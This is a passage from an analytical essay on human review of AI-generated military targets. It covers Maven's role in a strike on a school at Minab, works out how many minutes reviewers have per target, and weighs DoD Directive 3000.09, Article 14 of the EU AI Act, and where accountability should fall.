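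The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both trace the error to a record that people had failed to update. Albergotti's sources described how the process normally works, while Bloomberg's had taken part in the review of this strike, so Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on what Maven did, although it is anonymous and partly second-hand. If Bloomberg's account is right, Maven passed on an old human mistake so quickly that people had little chance to find it.

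In Erfan's retelling, some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, a job that Palantir says was not its responsibility. These staff were relying on a check that did not exist, which explains how the mistake could survive so many other checks. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition is not an admission of fault, but it suggests that software could have done some of this checking.

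### Eighty-six seconds a target

To review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single person working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If twenty reviewers divided the targets among them and all worked around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If the twenty split the day into three eight-hour shifts, six or seven would be on duty at a time, and each target would get less than 10 minutes.

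The single reviewer may be more realistic than it sounds, at least for checks on civilian harm. Erfan reports that Central Command's team for preventing such harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

These figures describe the pace of the strikes, which can differ greatly from the pace of review. If 20 reviewers had worked nonstop for the 48 hours before the war, they would have had almost an hour for each target. The time available also depends on the number of proposals. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes the first-day figure of more than 1,000 as strike options that Maven generated, while O'Connor describes it as targets struck. If reviewers reject half of what they see, they have to examine 2,000 proposals to approve 1,000 strikes, which leaves half as much time for each. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they took.

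Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on what evidence the reviewer can access. Suppose it takes 2 minutes to find the date of the latest image, 10 to compare it with an older one, and 10 to search public sources for signs of civilian use. A reviewer with 29 minutes can do all three, while one with 10 minutes has to skip the checks most likely to have revealed the school. Even an hour may not help if the reviewer can't open the system that stores the old images.

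Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. Twenty people working around the clock have 28,800 minutes in a day. If they spend 10 minutes on each of 900 straightforward targets, they have more than three hours for each of the remaining 100. The hard part is choosing the 100. A rule that flagged targets recorded as civilian or mixed would have missed Minab, which was recorded as a military site, but a rule that flagged any target nobody had verified for two years would probably have included it.

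### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 text requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve every shot.

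The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

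Maven seems to fall outside the requirement for senior review, because it recommends targets and a person selects them. A cruise missile that flies to an approved location isn't autonomous under this definition, whether the person who approved it had an hour or ten seconds. The definition depends on who selects the target, so it can't distinguish meaningful control from nominal approval. People who authorise the use of weapons covered by the directive must still take appropriate care and obey the law of war. That law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, but which precautions are feasible depends partly on how many reviewers the attacker employs and how fast it chooses to strike.

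Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

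These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, so Article 14 would cover a model like the one in the ambulance examples. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Maven without meeting Article 14.

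Neither text sets a minimum time for review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. An army could set such limits for itself before a war. If it allowed each reviewer 30 targets a day, approving 1,000 in a day would take 34 reviewers, and a commander with ten could approve at most 300. People who favor faster approval would object that an enemy might not observe the same limit. That objection is serious for mobile launchers and incoming missiles, which could have separate rules, but much weaker for buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

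### Who answers for the decision

Critics doubt that human approval means much at this pace. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told *The National* that approval could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London argues in MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets are not civilian. Approval that is only a formality can be worse than none if everyone else in the process takes less care because they expect the approver to catch mistakes. The Patriot crews described earlier had to approve each shot, and they still shot down friendly aircraft.

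Defenders of human approval can reply that removing the reviewer would not have corrected the record at Minab. A person may know something the database lacks, as the analyst who noticed the changes did, and even a mediocre reviewer can halve the errors in a good set of plans. People also made deadly mistakes before AI planned any strikes. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

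It is harder to defend human approval as a way of keeping somebody answerable when nobody had time to examine the decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call at Minab, though EconoTimes makes clear that this was his own assessment. Even if he is right, knowing who approved the target doesn't show whether that person could have discovered the school. An officer who had 86 seconds and an outdated record had less control over the outcome than almost anyone else involved, and blaming that officer alone would not fix the cause.

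Palantir knew what its software did and didn't check, so it bears some responsibility for making those limits clear to users. Its UK head, quoted by MyJoyOnline, says militaries should decide how they use AI in targeting. That is a reasonable position on who orders a strike, but it doesn't settle who should have made sure staff weren't expecting a warning Maven could not give.

The commanders and political leaders who set the pace, the staffing and the rules for using old intelligence probably had the most control. They made those choices without a countdown, and if CNN's sources are right, some senior officers had received warnings. But a commander held responsible for 13,000 targets as a group may never have to answer for any particular one. Armies avoid this by having a named officer approve each target. That is fair to the officer only if he or she can also return a target as unexamined,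 rather than having to approve or refuse it, and if the strike then doesn't go ahead. Commanders could also tell from the number of targets returned unexamined when they were asking for more than their staff could check.

Assigning responsibility also requires records of what the machine recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an American military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. The US Army has asked for a record of every action by its planned cyber-defence agents, so it evidently considers such records practical in at least one setting.

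Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. For fixed targets, some of that checking can happen before the war. If 20 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong, a team that investigates 50 chosen at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. At two hours per target, five people could finish the 100 hours of work in half a week.
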